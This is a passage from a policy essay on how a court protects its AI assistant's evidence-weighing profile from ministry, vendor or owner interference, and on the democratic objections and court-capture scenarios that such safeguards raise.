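| Safeguard | Editing or retraining | Purchasing terms | Pressure on vendor | Replacing the owners | Hosting, money and data | Unrequested update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own contract and budget | Stops edits by ministry staff | Stops | – | – | Stops a lapse in the licence | – |
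| Own hosting | Stops outside edits | – | Stops changes after delivery | – | Stops control of hosting | Stops |
| Published text and change log | Reveals edits, not retraining | Reveals, if the contract is public too | – | Reveals what new owners change | – | – |
| Consent of two bodies | Stops open changes | Stops, if new terms need consent | – | Stops, unless both bodies fall | – | – |
| Fixed versions with fingerprints | Reveals | – | Reveals a swapped model | – | Reveals a swap by the host | Reveals |
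| Retesting | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals, if outsiders run the tests | Reveals | Reveals |
| Statute | Makes it unlawful | Stops | – | Stops, until repeal | Can protect the budget | – |
| Right to sue | Reverses | Reverses | – | Reverses | Reverses | – |

Nothing in the table stops a vendor from shaping its next model to please the ministry before the court receives it. The court can defend itself by testing the model and buying another if it fails, but this requires a second vendor and enough money to switch. Replacing the owners is also dangerous, because new owners can sign a new contract, approve a new text and publish its fingerprint, and most of the other safeguards would then protect that text. A court with little money should probably spend it first on outside testing and on a second body whose consent the owners need.

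### Escaping elected control

If a court installs all of these safeguards, an opponent could fairly object that a few judges and committee members have put a set of values beyond the reach of anyone voters can dismiss. The clause may also be wrong. In many countries, a taxpayer who disputes an assessment has to prove that it is mistaken, so an assistant that gave the tax office's figures no special standing would misstate the law. If the legislature decided to make the ministry's mail log presumptively correct, a court whose profile ignored that decision would be usurping, in a small way, the legislature's constitutional power.

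Protection restricts who may change the profile, but the profile can still change. If the legislature passes a statute on mail logs, the assistant has to apply it, because the clause governs how the assistant weighs evidence only where the law leaves the matter open. The judges and the second body can amend the clause whenever they both agree. The minister can propose an amendment and argue for it in public, but can no longer make the change alone through an administrator's account or a purchasing form.

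This reply is right in principle, but it can fail in practice if the procedure is too slow to use. If fixing the tax problem takes three years and two committees, the profile may be effectively impossible to change, whoever has the authority to do so. A court could check this by recording how long uncontroversial corrections take, and simplify the procedure if they take more than a few months.

The reply is also weaker in a parliamentary system, because a government with a majority can rewrite the profile by statute. It would still have to publish a bill, which the opposition could attack and the courts could review. This protects the profile less than a veto would, but a change made by the ministry's administrator would face none of these checks.

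### A captured court

Both arguments change if the executive has already captured the court. *Das Justiz-Projekt* (Zillessen, Brandau and Laude, 2025) draws on about 70 research conversations with experts from all sixteen German states to examine how authoritarian populists could weaken or take over the courts. The weak points it lists include appointments, promotions, budgets and IT.

Suppose a government spends six years filling the court's senior posts with its supporters. The court's president, who owns the profile, then adds the exception for matters within the government's own knowledge. The court has its own contract and servers. It publishes the new text, and the fingerprints match. The government loses the next election, and its successor wants the old clause back. The court refuses, citing judicial independence.

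The objection is most convincing here, because the safeguards keep voters from repairing the damage. The reply holds only if the law never made the court the sole owner of the profile. If a cross-party committee had also needed to consent, the president couldn't have added the exception alone, unless the government controlled the committee too. The new majority can still legislate, but if the statute names the court as the only body that may change the profile, and a constitution protects that arrangement, the reply is false, because the people who may change the profile never will.

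If a second body must also approve the profile, a party with a veto there could block changes or demand concessions for its votes. According to Zillessen and colleagues, the far-right AfD has used such tactics in Thuringia's parliament, where it has blocked the election of members to the committee that selects judges and made its votes on vacant seats at the state constitutional court depend on political concessions. When the two bodies disagree, the last version both approved should stay in force, so that a party gains nothing by refusing to vote. This rule would stop a hostile party from removing good clauses, but after a capture it would also protect any bad clause that both bodies had approved.

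A procedure also can't show whether a change is a repair or an attack. Governments that change a court's rules claim to be repairing them, as Żurek and his predecessors did. The party-swap test can at least show the direction of a change. An amendment that reduces the ministry's advantage from 2.5 points to 0.5 has brought the assistant closer to the clause, while one that increases it to 5 points has not, whoever proposed it. The second body should run the test and publish the results before the change takes effect. The two sides would still argue about which cases to exclude on the grounds that the law itself favours the ministry.

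Capture of a court usually starts at the top, while most of the judges who hear benefit appeals still hold their posts and want to do the job properly. If the court's president can't change the clause alone, those judges keep seeing the note about the mail-room backlog near the top of the file. This doesn't stop judges loyal to the ministry, who can read a fair summary and still rule in its favor.
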